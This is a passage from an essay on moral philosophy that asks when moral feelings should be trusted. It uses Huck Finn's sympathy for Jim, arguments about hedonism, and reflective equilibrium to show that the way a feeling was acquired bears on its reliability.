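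Another of his polls suggests testing a feeling by imagining the situation from someone else's point of view. Only 38% of students thought that self-driving cars should swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill the rider. Most had pictured the scene from inside the car. After they discussed whose point of view they were taking, 57% were in favour, and a week later 63% were. If a feeling weakens when people change their point of view, it was probably due in part to the one they first took. The test assumes that a moral judgement should not depend on whose point of view a person takes, which most moral theories accept.

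### Huckleberry Finn and the training of a feeling

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. Huck decides to report him. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he tells them it is a white man. Later he writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is. But he remembers how Jim would stand Huck's watch to let him sleep, and he tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it.

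Huck's sympathy was a better moral guide than his judgement. He was repeating what his town had taught him, so the judgement was arguably hardly a considered one. But he did think hard about it, and a more bookish boy could have turned the town's beliefs into a theory and defended it.

Readers of *Huckleberry Finn* know that Huck's sympathy for Jim was right because they already think slavery is wrong. If a boy felt only contempt for Jim, but his aunt had convinced him that slavery is a crime, he would do better to follow his judgement. The novel is therefore a counterexample to the rule that judgement should always overrule feeling, but it doesn't support the opposite rule.

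The difference between the two boys' feelings lies in how they acquired them. According to Greene, a good intuition needs experience of similar cases and feedback that matches the right values. Railton agrees that people whose experience is unrepresentative or biased will have biased responses. Huck's sympathy came from weeks on a raft with Jim, who talked about his wife and children. Huck learned to think of himself as a thief from neighbours who had never asked Jim about slavery and approved of anyone who accepted it.

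A feeling therefore deserves trust only if both conditions hold. The horror of pushing may fail the data condition. The donor's glow at a photograph fails the training condition, because the reward that shaped it was the photograph, not the number of people helped. Greene thinks training also fails in disputes between groups, since people learn what earns approval in their own group. He imagines a prosecutor even more attuned to the jury than Railton's lawyer, who uses that skill to play on the jurors' racial prejudice and convict an innocent man. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues more generally that a sophisticated learning system can still produce intuitions that nobody has reason to trust.

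Experience also shapes how much people rely on careful reasoning. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* reports earlier findings that people come to rely more on weighing costs and benefits, or more on moral rules, depending on which has led to better outcomes for them. So someone who trusts calculation over feeling should ask the same questions about how they came to trust it.

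Greene judges whether a trainer is good by the values that "we" hold, as the people who finally evaluate the result. But Huck's neighbours could have said that they had trained him well and that his time on the raft had spoiled him. We can call them bad trainers only if we think that Jim's interests count. So knowing the history of a feeling helps only someone who already has some idea of what the feeling should respond to.

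### What a toothache proves

Pain and pleasure may seem to escape this difficulty. Someone with a toothache can be sure that it is bad without knowing its history. *Hedonists* hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, and some of them argue that people know this directly from how pleasure and pain feel. *The Certain Intrinsic Desirability of Pleasure*, a University of Oxford talk that sides with Mill, makes the related argument that if you want to feel pleasure for its own sake, it is certain that pleasure is desirable for you.

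Moore suspected that hedonism is popular because people mistakenly think pleasure is part of what "good" means. If it were, nobody could sensibly wonder whether it was good that the lecturer enjoyed her rival's humiliation, but people do wonder about such things.

A hedonist doesn't have to rely on the meaning of the word, though. The more serious problem is the phrase "for you". My toothache may make me certain that something bad is happening to me, but it doesn't make me certain about your toothache, which I can't feel. The natural reply is that my pain is bad because of how it feels, and yours feels the same, so yours must be just as bad. This is a good argument, and it may be the best reason to care about strangers' pain. But it depends on the principle that it makes no difference whose pain it is, and I don't learn that principle by feeling pain, since a thoroughly selfish person can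 feel pain as keenly as anyone.

The feeling of pleasure also can't establish that *only* pleasure is good. Someone who enjoys reading a letter from an old friend learns from the feeling that the enjoyment is pleasant, but not whether the friendship has value apart from that enjoyment.

### Checking one response against another

Readers of *Huckleberry Finn* correct Huck's conscience by appealing to what really matters, but they presumably learned what really matters partly by being moved. Svavarsdóttir raises this as a general puzzle. People question their attachments by asking whether the things they are attached to have value. To find out whether something has value for its own sake, they get as clear as they can about what it is like and see whether it moves them, or at least whether they can imagine valuing it. But the attachments they are questioning produce these responses. A man who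 wonders whether his career deserves his devotion pictures the work as vividly as he can, and he feels drawn to it because he is already devoted to it.

Lewis's ideal conditions offer one solution, since the response we have when we imagine something vividly could correct the one we have when we only half understand it. Svavarsdóttir thinks such theories fit the way people find out what is valuable, as the theories were designed to do. She also considers the objection "So what?" If the man doubts his devotion to his career, it isn't obvious why he should be reassured to learn that he would still feel it after imagining the work more fully.

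Another answer is that no response has to serve as its own check. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, observes that people who explain away one feeling nearly always take another at face value. Suppose we say that a man idealises a woman because he is uneasy about simply desiring her. We discredit the idealising but still assume that he really did find her attractive. Johnston is writing about qualities such as charm and repulsiveness, but moral feelings seem similar. The donor who dismisses the glow produced by the photograph is still moved by the thought of the people the health fund could help.

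The method of *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, extends this to everything a person believes about morality. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. Singer thinks the trolley research discredits the method, because the method gives weight to unreliable intuitions. The philosopher Folke Tersman replied that a wide version of the method can take into account evidence that intuitions are unreliable. Greene recommends a similar version, which he calls "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, where people also consider scientific findings about how they reach their judgements.

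This answers the puzzle about method, since people can rebuild their moral views a piece at a time, relying on some responses while they question others. But the resulting views may still be false. A slaveholder who dismissed his moments of pity as weakness could make the rest of his beliefs fit together very well. Huck had one strong feeling that conflicted with nearly everything he had been taught, and if he had looked only for the best overall fit, he might have posted the letter. Also asking how he came to have the feeling, and whether his neighbours had ever had to consider what Jim wanted, would have given him a reason to keep it.
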